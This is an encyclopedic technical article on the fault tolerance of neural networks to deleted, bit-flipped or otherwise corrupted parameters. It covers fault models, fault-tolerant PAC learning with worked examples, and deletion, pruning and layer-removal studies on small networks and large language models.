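# Fault tolerance of neural networks to removed or corrupted parameters

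## Parameters, faults and what it means to tolerate them

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A programmer fixes the arithmetic, and a training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks range in size from a few dozen parameters to the billions in a large language model. Fault tolerance is a network's ability to keep working when some of its parameters change after training, whether because a memory cell has failed, an engineer has rounded the numbers to save space, or somebody has tampered with them. It matters most in spacecraft, vehicles and industrial control, where a wrong output can do harm and nobody can easily stop the machine to retrain the network.

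### Neurons, layers and stored numbers

The unit of the arithmetic is the neuron, a biological name for something much simpler than a nerve cell. It takes several input numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products together with one further parameter (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Older networks mostly used a sigmoid for f, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat for large positive or negative sums. The step function is simpler, giving 1 when the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. f must be nonlinear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so stacking neurons without a nonlinearity would add nothing.

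Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the network's input, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before it, and the last layer produces the network's output. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* (Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka, 1994), a study for the US Air Force, describes a network with three inputs, four neurons in a middle ("hidden") layer and two output neurons. Each hidden neuron has three weights and a bias, and each output neuron has four weights and a bias, so the network has 16 + 10 = 26 parameters.

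An ordinary computer stores the parameters in memory as patterns of bits, and the processor fetches them whenever it runs the network. Some special chips hold each weight beside the circuit that multiplies by it. *A Generic Architecture for Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Systems* (Raffel, Mann and colleagues, 1989) describes a test chip from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that used four bits for the size of a weight and one for its sign. A single flipped bit can change such a weight slightly or reverse its effect, depending on which bit flips. If the weight is 5, stored as 0101 with a positive sign, flipping the last of the four bits changes it to 4, flipping the first changes it to 13, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −5.

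### Where faults come from

Some faults are permanent. Every large silicon wafer has manufacturing defects, and a defective memory cell may return 0 no matter what is written to it. Engineers call this a stuck-at fault. Other faults are transient. For example, a charged particle can pass through a memory cell and flip its bit, but the cell works normally again once it is rewritten. According to *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (Wu, Wang and Grama, 2024), permanent faults are usually modeled as stuck-at faults and transient ones as random bit flips.

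Transient errors can come from low voltage as well as radiation. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) point out in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* that the energy a logic gate needs to switch grows with the square of the voltage, so a chip run at 70 per cent of its normal voltage would use about half the energy per switch. It would also make occasional random errors, which a designer may well accept if the network can tolerate them.

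By contrast, every weight is always slightly wrong in an analogue chip, which represents weights by a physical quantity such as electric charge. The chip in *A Reconfigurable Analog VLSI Neural Network Chip* stored its weights as charges on capacitors. They were usable only to a precision of about 1 per cent of full scale, because charge leaked away and the switches that set it added extra charge. Digital circuits avoid most of this error by using switches that are either on or off, as a Bell Labs article, *Principles and Implementation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1989), explains.

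Designers also damage networks on purpose. Pruning sets weights to zero to make a network smaller, which amounts to many deletion faults at once. Quantization rounds every weight to fewer bits. McCourt and colleagues regard quantization as far gentler than faulty hardware because it moves each weight by a bounded and predictable amount. A network that tolerates quantization may therefore not tolerate faulty hardware. Even so, large language models often lose their more advanced abilities when they are quantized.

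Finally, an attacker who gains access to the memory can choose which bits to change. The attacker may cause the same kind of bit flip that radiation does, but can look for the bits where a flip does the most damage. Random faults, which come from a fixed probability distribution, are therefore treated separately from adversarial faults, which are the most damaging faults in some allowed set.

### Damage elsewhere than in the parameters

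A network can make mistakes even when every parameter is intact, because the input is noisy or someone has altered it to cause an error. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) uses the term "input faults" for this, which makes the problem sound more like parameter faults than it is. The paper concludes that modern architectures may have some tolerance to internal faults while lacking it for altered inputs. Mehrotra and colleagues had already declined to count noisy data as a fault, because a network may handle noisy inputs well and broken connections badly, or the other way round.

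Damaged training data affects the parameters before they reach their final values. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) shows that when positive examples from one protected group are rare, even a very small amount of corruption in the data can produce a biased model. A hardware check would not detect the problem, because the memory correctly stores the values that training produced. *Model Repair* (2020) instead studies when one can recover a sound model that was corrupted after training. Its result requires many more parameters than observations, and redundancy in the way the training method uses those parameters.

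Damage to an intermediate value, such as a neuron's output, is harder to distinguish from damage to a parameter. *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) lists the places where an error can enter a neuron: the incoming signal, the weight or its multiplication, the sum, and the function f. Errors in different places can have the same effect. A neuron stuck at 0 acts as if every weight leaving it were zero. A neuron stuck at 1 acts as if those weights were zero and the biases in the next layer had changed. For similar reasons, *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) treats neuron failure as a kind of weight failure.

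Temporary errors correspond less exactly to parameter faults. McCourt and colleagues simulate a chip that checks its arithmetic after every four multiplications and discards those four products if the check fails. Discarding them has the same effect on that calculation as setting four weights to zero, but the stored weights do not change.

### Masking and graceful degradation

"Tolerating" a fault can mean two things. The first is masking, where the damaged network gives the same output as the intact one, or one so close that the user can treat it as the same. Suppose a neuron with a step function has a weighted sum of 3. A fault that lowers the sum to 1 leaves the output at 1 and changes nothing downstream, but a fault that lowers it to −1 changes the output to 0. Piuri describes the same effect for the sigmoid, where an error disappears almost entirely if the sum stays on the flat part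 of the curve. Masking depends on the input, however. For another input the intact sum might be only 1, and the same fault could then change the output.

Graceful degradation is a weaker requirement: the output may get worse as the damage grows, but only gradually. A network that masks most faults completely is not necessarily better off than one that only degrades gracefully, as an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues shows. One network has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs their average. A second network outputs the first input and ignores the other 99. Both output 1 when intact. If each input connection fails independently with probability 0.01, the output falls by 0.01 on average in both networks.

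The averaging network masks no faults, since each lost connection removes a hundredth of the output, but it will hardly ever lose more than a few hundredths. The copying network masks every fault on 99 of its connections, but the remaining one is a single point of failure, and losing it removes the whole output. The average error is the same for both networks, so reporting only the average would hide this difference. The difference shows in the variance of the error, which is about p/n for the averaging network and about p for the copying network, with n inputs and failure probability p.

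Whether graceful degradation is good enough also depends on whether the network can recover. If engineers can detect the fault and retrain the network, a temporary loss of quality may be acceptable. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2016) argue that critical applications cannot tolerate further learning while they run, so they ask how many neurons can fail when there is no recovery phase.

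### Loss, risk and the amount of data

The harm from a fault varies with the input, so a fair measure has to average over inputs. In learning theory, the loss measures the error on one example. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk is the average loss over the distribution from which examples come. A learner cannot observe this distribution directly and has to work from a sample. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as its parameters vary, and training selects one of them.

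The VC dimension of a hypothesis class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. In one very small class, for example, each function has a single parameter t and labels a number x as 1 if x is at least t, and as 0 otherwise. This class can label the point 3 both ways, since t = 2 gives it the label 1 and t = 4 gives it 0. For the points 3 and 5, thresholds of 6, 4 and 2 give the labels (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but no threshold gives (1, 0), because any t low enough to label 3 as 1 also labels 5 as 1. Any two points have an impossible labeling for the same reason, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

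The VC dimension matters because a class that can produce every labelling of a sample can fit any labels, even random ones, so a good fit is little evidence of how well the learner will do on new examples. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to get within a given distance of the lowest risk in the class, with a given confidence. For binary labels, it grows roughly as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, ε is the permitted excess risk and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Halving ε quadruples the number of examples needed.

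Suppose the right threshold is 4 and a chip stores it as 0100. If the first bit flips, the threshold becomes 12, and the network mislabels every input from 4 up to 12. The risk rises by the share of inputs that fall in this range, which may be zero. The damaged network still computes a threshold function, so the fault has moved it to another member of the same class.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in fault tolerance. If two identical hidden neurons feed one output, output weights of 1 and 0 compute the same function as weights of ½ and ½, but removing the first connection eliminates the signal in the first case and halves it in the second. Wu and colleagues therefore treat two parameter settings as different even when they compute the same function. The ordinary training loss measures only the intact network's error, so it is equal for both settings and does not favor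 the more tolerant one.

### The belief in natural fault tolerance

This point was easy to overlook in the 1980s, when the comparison with the brain was most persuasive. People lose nerve cells all the time without losing particular memories. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recovers a whole stored memory from a fragment, and reported that its collective behaviour was "only weakly sensitive" to the failure of individual devices. He also noted that the model would suit integrated circuits. Andreou and Kontogiorgis, in *Fault Tolerance in Analog VLSI*, credit him with envisioning chips far less sensitive to failing elements than ordinary computers.

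Hardware builders had a practical reason to hope he was right, because connecting many neurons is easier on a whole silicon wafer than across separate chips, but a whole wafer always contains defects. Yasunaga, Masuda and colleagues (1993), in *Self-learning digital neural network using wafer-scale LSI*, put more than 1,000 neurons on eight wafers and relied on the network's fault tolerance, together with special techniques for handling defects, to make the machine usable. It could learn a simple logical function even with defective neurons in its hidden layer. This is good evidence that a network can tolerate defects present during training, when the healthy neurons can adjust to them, but much weaker evidence that it can tolerate faults that occur afterwards. Raffel and colleagues were more cautious about their own wafers. They expected near-future systems to have far less redundancy than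 the brain and planned to test every connection.

Studies soon cast doubt on the idea that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* found that Hopfield-type networks are not fault tolerant by definition, and that their degree of tolerance depends heavily on which physical faults one assumes. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* concluded that tolerance has to come from a suitable learning scheme. In *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, Segee (1992) called the inference from brains to artificial networks "simply not true", after finding that losing one parameter could ruin what a network had learned. Mehrotra and colleagues attributed the error to the assumption that many neurons must mean useful redundancy. Tolerance requires spare neurons, but nothing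 in standard training arranges them so that one can take over from another. The usual advice on training may even have reduced tolerance. In *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, Sum (2007) observes that pruning redundant neurons to improve prediction leaves a network in which each remaining neuron is important.

Interest in the subject revived with deep networks and the chips built to run them. Torres-Huitzil and Girau (2017), in *Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks*, gave the declining reliability of semiconductors as a reason for interest, and *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review since updated, covers 220 articles published between January 2019 and March 2024. Energy is now another motive. McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of language models, the largest with about a billion parameters, on simulated faulty hardware.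 Models trained without faults were very fragile when faults were introduced, whereas models trained with the same faults they would later run with lost less and less of their useful capacity as they grew beyond a certain size. Both sides of the old argument were therefore partly right, since large networks can become very tolerant of faults, but ordinary training does not make them so.

An engineer who must vouch for a particular network therefore has to start by describing the faults, because a claim of tolerance means little unless it specifies which parameters can change, by how much, and whether chance or an opponent selects them. The engineer then tests the network by injecting such faults. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since even the network with 26 parameters has about 67 million possible combinations of deletions, so the engineer also has to bound the damage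 by calculation. If the tests or the bound are disappointing, the engineer can try to learn better parameters, and then needs to know how many examples that takes. The engineer has to protect against any remaining weakness with redundancy or error-correcting memory.

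## Describing the faults precisely

Wu and colleagues' framework, which they call fault-tolerant PAC learning, includes a notation for describing faults. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the learner gets close to the best available result with high probability. The framework covers almost any damage to the parameters, so the engineer still has to decide which damage to allow for.

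### The fault map and the faulty loss

Let W be the set of all parameter settings that an architecture permits. Each w in W is one complete list of weights, and h(w, x) is the network's output on input x with those weights. Examples are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, drawn from an unknown distribution D. The loss ℓ is again 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

The fault map U describes the damage. For each setting w, U(w) is a set of probability distributions over W. Each distribution in the set is one way in which the damage might fall: it gives the probability that weights meant to be w end up as some other setting w′. The faulty loss of w on one example is

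ℓ_U(w; x, y) = sup_{p ∈ U(w)} E_{w′∼p} [ ℓ(h(w′, x), y) ]

Here "sup" (supremum) is the largest value the expression can reach, or the limit it approaches if there is no largest. The formula can be read as a short game. An example (x, y) arrives at a network with weights w. An adversary who knows all three picks a distribution p from U(w). Chance then draws the damaged weights w′ from p, and the network gives its output using w′. The faulty loss is the expected loss at the end of the game, and the fault-tolerant risk is its average over the data:

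R_U(w) = E_{(x,y)∼D} [ ℓ_U(w; x, y) ]

If U(w) contains only one distribution for each w, the adversary has nothing to choose and the faults are random. The distribution may depend on w, so it can describe real memory errors, which depend on what the memory holds. *EDEN* (2019) describes a system that saves energy by running ordinary memory chips (DRAM) at reduced voltage or with shortened timings. In its measurements, shortened timings made flips from 0 to 1 more likely, while reduced voltage made flips from 1 to 0 more likely. Weights stored mostly as 1s therefore face different faults from weights stored mostly as 0s.

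If instead every distribution in U(w) puts probability 1 on a single setting, the faults are called adversarial. U(w) is then a set of damaged settings, and the adversary picks the worst one for each example.

Between these extremes, U(w) contains several distributions, and the faults are still random under each one. This suits an engineer who knows what kind of fault to expect but not how often it will occur. For example, if each weight fails independently with some unknown probability between 0 and 0.01, U(w) contains one distribution for each possible failure rate. The adversary chooses the rate, and the weights that fail are then drawn at random.

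### Deletion faults

To describe deletion faults, let E be the set of connections (edges) in the network, each carrying one weight, and let S be a family of subsets of E. The adversary picks one subset A from S and sets the weight of every connection in A to zero, which gives the damaged setting w_A. The list of damaged settings, U(w), contains w_A for every A in S. For random deletions, a probability distribution on S replaces the adversary's choice.

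The family S depends on what the engineer knows about the hardware. Take the network with 26 parameters described earlier, and treat each bias as the weight of a connection from a constant input. If any one parameter can fail, S has 26 members. If up to two can fail, it has 352, counting the case where none does. If any combination can fail, it has about 67 million. But if the only possible fault is the loss of one hidden neuron, S has four members, each containing the two connections that leave that neuron. If the memory stores eight parameters to a row and only whole rows fail, S again has four members, but each contains the parameters stored in one row.

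The empty set, which stands for no damage, is easy to forget. Leaving it out of S assumes that a fault always occurs, which can make a bad network look good. Suppose a neuron has a single weight of −1 and outputs 1 when its sum is zero or more. On an input of 1 with label 1, its sum is −1, so it wrongly outputs 0. Deleting the weight raises the sum to 0 and corrects the output. If S contains only this deletion, the faulty loss is 0, even though the undamaged neuron gives the wrong output. Adding the empty set raises the loss to 1.

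### Two settings that compute the same function

Consider a neuron with three inputs, each −1 or 1, that outputs 1 when w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is zero or more. With weights (3, 1, 1), the sum always has the same sign as x₁, because the other two terms change the sum by at most 2. With weights (1, 0, 0), the sum is x₁ itself, so the two settings give the same output on all eight possible inputs.

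Now suppose that the only two examples are (1, 1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1, −1) with label 0, and that they occur with equal probability. A fault deletes exactly one weight.

| Deleted weight | (3, 1, 1) becomes | Sums on the two inputs | (1, 0, 0) becomes | Sums on the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | (0, 1, 1) | 2 and −2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| w₂ | (3, 0, 1) | 4 and −4 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 |
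| w₃ | (3, 1, 0) | 4 and −4 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 |

The neuron with weights (3, 1, 1) never errs, so its fault-tolerant risk is 0 however the deleted weight is chosen. The neuron with weights (1, 0, 0) fails if it loses w₁, because its sum is then 0 and it outputs 1 for both inputs, which is wrong for (−1, −1, −1). An adversary deletes w₁ whenever that input arrives, so the risk is 1/2. A uniformly random deletion removes w₁ a third of the time, so the risk is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In an intermediate case, where chance selects the weight but an adversary can raise the probability of deleting any one weight to as much as 1/2, the risk is 1/4.

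Wu and colleagues define U on parameter settings because a measure that depended only on the function a network computes would give both settings the same value. Most of classical learning theory does not require distinguishing between such settings.

The advantage of (3, 1, 1) also depends on the data. Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and the correct label is 1 exactly when x₁ = 1. After losing w₁, the neuron with weights (3, 1, 1) decides by x₂ + x₃ and gets four of the eight inputs wrong. The neuron with weights (1, 0, 0) also gets four wrong after the same loss. Both settings therefore have a risk of 1/2 under an adversary and 1/6 under random deletion. Earlier, the extra weights could replace w₁ only because x₂ and x₃ always carried the same information as x₁.

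### Which parameters, how many and how far

The simplest assumption is that every parameter is equally likely to be affected. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) studied chips that run at low voltage and assumed that every bit of every weight flips with the same probability. They argue that a more detailed model requires test equipment and careful measurement of each chip, and may fit only the chips measured. An engineer might reasonably exclude weights in protected memory after checking that the protection can correct the expected errors. A common error-correcting code repairs one flipped bit in each 64-bit word. At a bit error rate of 1 per cent, 13.5 per cent of words contain two or more flipped bits, which is more than the code can repair.

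A study can specify the number of faults as a fixed count or as a rate. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped a single bit per trial in language models with roughly four to nine billion parameters, partly because one flip is the smallest possible disturbance and partly because error correction does not fully protect every GPU. The main network that Stutz and colleagues tested is much smaller, with 5.5 million eight-bit weights, but a bit error rate of 1 per cent flips about 440,000 of its bits. A fixed count suits rare events such as a particle strike, while a rate suits low voltage, which puts every memory cell at risk. The choice also affects comparisons between networks of different sizes, because a larger network has more faults at a fixed rate, but a smaller share of it is damaged at a fixed count.

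Some fault models limit the size of each change instead of the number of changes. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) let every weight in a layer change at once, but by no more than a fixed amount for that layer. This describes rounding or slow drift in an analogue chip well, but it describes bit flips in floating-point numbers poorly, because a limit loose enough to allow the largest flips would allow almost any change. Floating-point numbers store a value as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that flipping the highest bit of the exponent in one common 16-bit format turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

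A network can gain tolerance under one fault model and none under another. Doubling the weights (3, 1, 1) to (6, 2, 2) changes neither the function nor the effect of any deletion. But if each weight can move by up to 2, the sum on the input (1, 1, 1) can fall from 5 to −1 for (3, 1, 1), which changes the output, and only from 10 to 4 for (6, 2, 2). Larger weights therefore help against changes of a fixed size, but not against bit flips in the storage scheme that Stutz and colleagues used. In that scheme, the range of stored values expands to fit the largest weight, and the error from a flip grows with the range.

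### Random or chosen

Random faults are the natural model for radiation, wear and low voltage, provided the engineer can estimate the probabilities. An adversarial model suits tampering, as well as cases where the engineer does not trust the estimated probabilities or needs a guarantee that covers every fault on a list. For a given list, the adversarial risk is at least as high as the random risk whatever the probabilities are, so if the adversarial risk is low, the random risk is too.

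However, the adversarial model can be very pessimistic. If one of a million possible deletions causes an error on some input, the adversarial loss on that input is 1, the same as if all million did. An engineer who relies on this loss may reject a network that would almost never fail in practice. Learning a network that withstands an adversary can also take far more data than learning one that withstands random faults.

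### A new fault for each input or one for all

The definition of faulty loss lets the adversary choose new damage for each input. Wu and colleagues mention a variation in which the adversary alters the network only once, so the same damage applies to all inputs. The loss can differ greatly between the two versions.

A neuron with weights (−1, −1) outputs 1 when its weighted sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 0) with probability 3/4 and (0, 1) with probability 1/4, and the correct label is 0 in both cases. The intact neuron has a sum of −1 on both inputs, so it is always right. Deleting w₁ makes it wrong only on (1, 0), and deleting w₂ makes it wrong only on (0, 1). An adversary who can delete a different weight for each input always causes an error, so the risk is 1. An adversary who must delete the same weight for every input deletes w₁, and the risk is 3/4. If a random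 fault deletes one of the two weights with equal probability, the risk is 1/2.

The per-input adversary can do at least as much damage as the one-time adversary, because it can make the same choice for every input. It is also less realistic, because the attacker would have to see each input and rewrite the memory before the network processed it. Someone who tampers with the memory once makes a single choice for all later inputs. The faulty loss therefore usually overstates the danger from tampering, but a network with a low fault-tolerant risk is safe against both kinds of attacker.

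The timing of random faults doesn't affect the average risk, but it does affect how errors are spread across devices. In the same example, if every input brings a new random deletion, every device is wrong half the time in the long run. If each device instead has one permanent deletion, half the devices are wrong on 3/4 of inputs and the other half on 1/4, so the average is still 1/2. Low-voltage memory behaves more like the second case. According to Stutz and colleagues, the pattern of failing cells usually stays the same for a given chip and voltage but differs from chip to chip as if at random. They report both the average error and its spread over 50 random patterns, which gives some idea of how much chips would vary.

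It is less obvious what counts as one input for a language model, because the model runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and a single answer may take hundreds of runs. Huang and colleagues compared flips in stored weights with flips in intermediate results, both introduced while the model was reading the prompt. On a set of programming problems, average accuracy across three models was 42.4 per cent without faults, 40.2 per cent with a flipped intermediate result and 38.2 per cent with a flipped weight. They attribute the larger loss from weight flips to the damaged weight affecting every later step of the answer, while a wrong intermediate result directly affects only one run. In these tests a weight fault lasts for one whole answer, so it makes sense to treat the prompt and its answer together as one input.

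Whether a fault persists also matters during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that a transient arithmetic error leaves nothing behind in the hardware, because the next calculation starts afresh. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanent GPU faults during the training of language models and found four kinds of failure, only one of which would have appeared in a study of transient faults.

### Faults that leave the hypothesis class

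Wu and colleagues consider only "proper" fault types, which turn one member of the hypothesis class into another. Their result that random faults require no more data than ordinary learning depends on this condition.

Parameter faults meet the condition as long as W includes every setting that the damage can produce. If W allows only weights between −1 and 1, deletions stay inside the class, but a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ does not. Some flips produce the special codes for infinity or "not a number", which are not real numbers. The safest definition of W covers every bit pattern that the memory can hold and states what the network outputs for each.

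Other faults produce a network outside the class, however broadly one defines W. Suppose faulty wiring makes a single neuron output 1 exactly when its first two inputs differ. No choice of weights makes an intact neuron do this, so the fault is improper. Altered inputs, if treated as a type of fault, are generally improper too.

Learning theory already uses "proper" in a different sense. A proper learner must return a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of three members. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes a learner as "almost proper" because what it returns is similar to a member of the class. A proper fault type instead concerns what damage can do to a network after the learner has returned it.

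Neither property implies the other. A proper learner might return a single neuron that faulty wiring then moves outside the class, while an improper learner might return a vote of three neurons whose only possible faults are deletions. The vote is not in W, so U does not apply to it directly. The engineer has to specify separately how faults affect the three neurons and whether the circuit that counts their votes can fail.

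### Faults that strike together

Probably the most common mistake in describing faults is to assume that they are independent. On the earlier examples (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), the neuron with weights (3, 1, 1) errs only if it loses all three weights, and then only on (−1, −1, −1). If each weight is lost independently with probability 0.01, the risk of error, averaged over the two examples, is one in two million. If the three weights share a memory row that fails as a whole with probability 0.01, the risk is one in 200. The weights (1, 0, 0) have a risk of one in 200 in both cases, so a shared row removes the entire advantage of (3, 1, 1), although no single weight has become more likely to fail.

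Hardware faults often affect several bits together. In HBM3, a type of memory used with AI chips, one driver circuit typically serves 32 bits of each access, and Ko and colleagues explain that a single defective driver can corrupt all of them. If the weights are 16 bits long and stored side by side, that damages two neighbouring weights. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from two chips. The errors on one were close to random and independent, but on the other they lined up along columns, where they could hit the most significant bit of many weights together.

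The processor's own circuits also produce patterned errors. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted results had become zero. Among results with flipped bits, fewer than 40 per cent had only one flip, and the corrupted values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory. These figures describe the results of calculations, not stored weights, so they do not apply directly to parameter faults. But they show that damaging each number independently can be a poor imitation of a hardware defect.

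One remedy is to compare several error models with measurements. *EDEN* uses four models of memory errors: uniformly random, concentrated in certain columns, concentrated in certain rows, and dependent on the stored values. It selects the model most likely to have produced the errors measured on the chip. When two models fit about equally well, it uses the uniform one, partly because injecting uniform errors takes less computing time. This is reasonable if the measurements cannot distinguish the models, but it does not justify assuming uniform errors without measuring.

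Measurements can also show false patterns. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) published a correction to their field study of DDR4 memory after finding a bug in how they decoded the logged addresses. Some faults they had classified as affecting part of a row were single-bit faults.

Even an accurate fault pattern may cover too few cases. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern with a bit error rate of 2.5 per cent, it misclassified 7.4 per cent of test images under that pattern, but 61.6 per cent under random patterns with the same rate. A similar network's error rose from 7.9 to 14.1 per cent when they removed some of the faults from its training pattern, lowering the bit error rate to 1 per cent, although every remaining fault had been present in training. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a network that tolerates the heaviest expected damage will tolerate lighter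 damage, and the fault map has to include both.

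## Testing a network by removing weights, neurons and layers

Deletion is the easiest fault to inject because it requires no special hardware or knowledge of how the memory stores numbers. An engineer sets some weights to zero, runs the damaged network on examples that were not used in training, and records how much worse it performs. Researchers call this ablation when they use it to find out what a part of the network does. Most evidence on deletion comes from ablation or pruning, so it often needs some reinterpretation before it can be applied to fault tolerance.

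### Running a deletion test

The engineer first chooses what to remove, which should match the fault map. Removing a single weight is suitable for simulating a dead memory cell. Removing a neuron deletes every weight that leaves it, which can be thousands in a large model.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which can also be tested by removing attention heads or whole layers. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of ordinary neurons. Each layer adds its results to a running total that passes up the stack, so when a layer is removed, the total passes unchanged to the next one. Removing one layer from a model with eight billion parameters and 32 layers deletes roughly 200 million weights.

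The order of removal also matters. Random deletion estimates the damage from a typical fault. Deleting the least important units first shows how much the network can lose in the best case, and deleting the most important first is a way to search for the worst case. For the same network, the three orders can give very different curves of damage against the amount removed.

The engineer then deletes a growing share of the units without retraining, measures performance on several tasks at each step, and plots it against the fraction removed. The plot should mark the score expected from guessing, such as 25 per cent on questions with four choices. If the units are chosen at random, the test needs many repeats. When 1 per cent of the possible selections ruin the network, ten random selections have about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them, and it takes about 300 to cut that chance to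 5 per cent.

### Why retraining answers a different question

People who prune networks usually retrain them afterwards. This makes sense for compression, but it tests whether the remaining parameters can learn the task. A fault-tolerance test checks whether the trained network still works without retraining.

A test run only after retraining can miss the damage caused by removing a weight. On the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), the neuron with weights (1, 0, 0) from the earlier example is wrong half the time after losing its first weight, because it fails on every negative example. Retraining could then find the weights (0, 1, 1), which get both inputs right, so a test after retraining would show no loss of accuracy.

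*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports removing layers from language models and then training them to turn texts into numerical summaries. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the layers did little harm. The task evidently needs fewer layers than the models have, but because the models were trained after the removal, the result doesn't show how a model would perform if it lost half its layers while in use.

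### Single faults in small networks

*Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (Phatak and Koren, 1995) tested the belief that neural networks are naturally fault tolerant by simulating permanent stuck-at faults one at a time. Networks without spare units tolerated single faults fairly well and degraded gracefully. Tolerating every possible single fault was much harder, and Phatak and Koren proved that it always takes at least threefold redundancy. They also found that testing a small random sample of the connections gave nearly the same estimate of partial tolerance as testing all of them, and that the estimate improved as networks grew. Sampling is therefore useful for measuring average tolerance, but it can easily miss a critical connection.

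Piuri trained many small networks to sort points into the same six classes. The networks ranged from the smallest that could do the task to about twice that size, so the results could show whether spare neurons helped. An error in a single weight had a small effect, and retraining removed almost all of it. An error in a whole neuron was serious, and retraining reduced the harm but left errors too large to ignore, especially when the neuron was in the output layer, where no other neuron could replace it.

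Extra neurons did not consistently help, since some of the larger networks did worse than medium-sized ones when an input neuron was faulty. Piuri also found that faults did more harm to networks whose original training had stopped early. He concluded that designers cannot rely on learning alone to mask faults and must add hardware protection where simulation shows a weakness.

Despite their different tones, both studies found that many single faults do little harm and some do a lot. Piuri's networks were tiny, and a single neuron made up a large share of each, so his results do not settle what happens in a network with billions of parameters.

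### Choosing which weights to delete first

The obvious way to rank weights is by size, on the assumption that small ones matter least. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990) proposed a better ranking in *Optimal Brain Damage*. At the end of training, the loss sits near the bottom of a valley, so a tiny change to any weight barely affects it. What matters for a larger change is how sharply the valley curves in that direction. If h is the curvature (the second derivative of the loss) for a weight w, deleting the weight raises the loss by about

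½ × h × w²

Suppose one weight is 2 with curvature 0.1, and another is 0.5 with curvature 4. Deleting the large weight increases the loss by ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2, and deleting the small one increases it by ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5. Ranking by size would remove the small weight first, even though deleting it increases the loss more.

The score is computed for each weight separately, so it can be misleading when several weights fail together. In the example, adding the two scores predicts that deleting both weights will raise the loss by 0.7. But the weights may interact, and the exact increase under this approximation is 0.7 plus the product of the two weights (here 1) times their cross-curvature. The loss rises by 1.2 if the cross-curvature is 0.5, but by only 0.2 if it is −0.5, because the second deletion then undoes some of the harm from the first.

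LeCun and colleagues tested the ranking on a network that recognized handwritten digits. Before any retraining, deleting weights by this ranking raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. Deleting weights at random raised the error so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used a score that is easier to compute, the size of the weight multiplied by the size of its input. For a single linear neuron with squared error, this score ranks weights in the same order as Optimal Brain Damage, because the curvature is then the average squared input. On the LLaMA family of language models, deleting weights by this score without any retraining worked clearly better than deleting them by size alone.

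Pruning results like these are weak evidence of fault tolerance because the removed weights are carefully chosen, whereas hardware faults can affect any weight.

### Removing whole layers

By 2024 several groups had reported that language models could lose many of their layers and still do well on standard tests, most of which were multiple-choice. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, compared such tests with tasks in which the model writes out an answer. They removed a quarter of the layers from models with two to eight billion parameters and retrained the pruned models on answers from the intact ones. A Llama model recovered about 90 per cent of its original score on the multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on the written-answer tasks.

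Retraining hid much of the damage even there. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the intact Llama model scored 79.3 per cent and the pruned one 0.9 per cent. Training the pruned model specifically on such problems raised its score to 51.5 per cent. The 0.9 per cent figure is the relevant one for engineers whose systems cannot be retrained in use.

They also removed one layer at a time without retraining. Removing some layers, such as early ones in a Qwen model and some deeper ones in Llama, had almost no effect. Removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming but left summaries about as good as before. Some damaged models rambled, but near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama the text was still mostly fluent. The models had lost more basic skills. After losing a layer near the middle, some often failed questions such as (7 + 5) − 6, where only the first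 token of the answer counted. Others stopped closing brackets in code.

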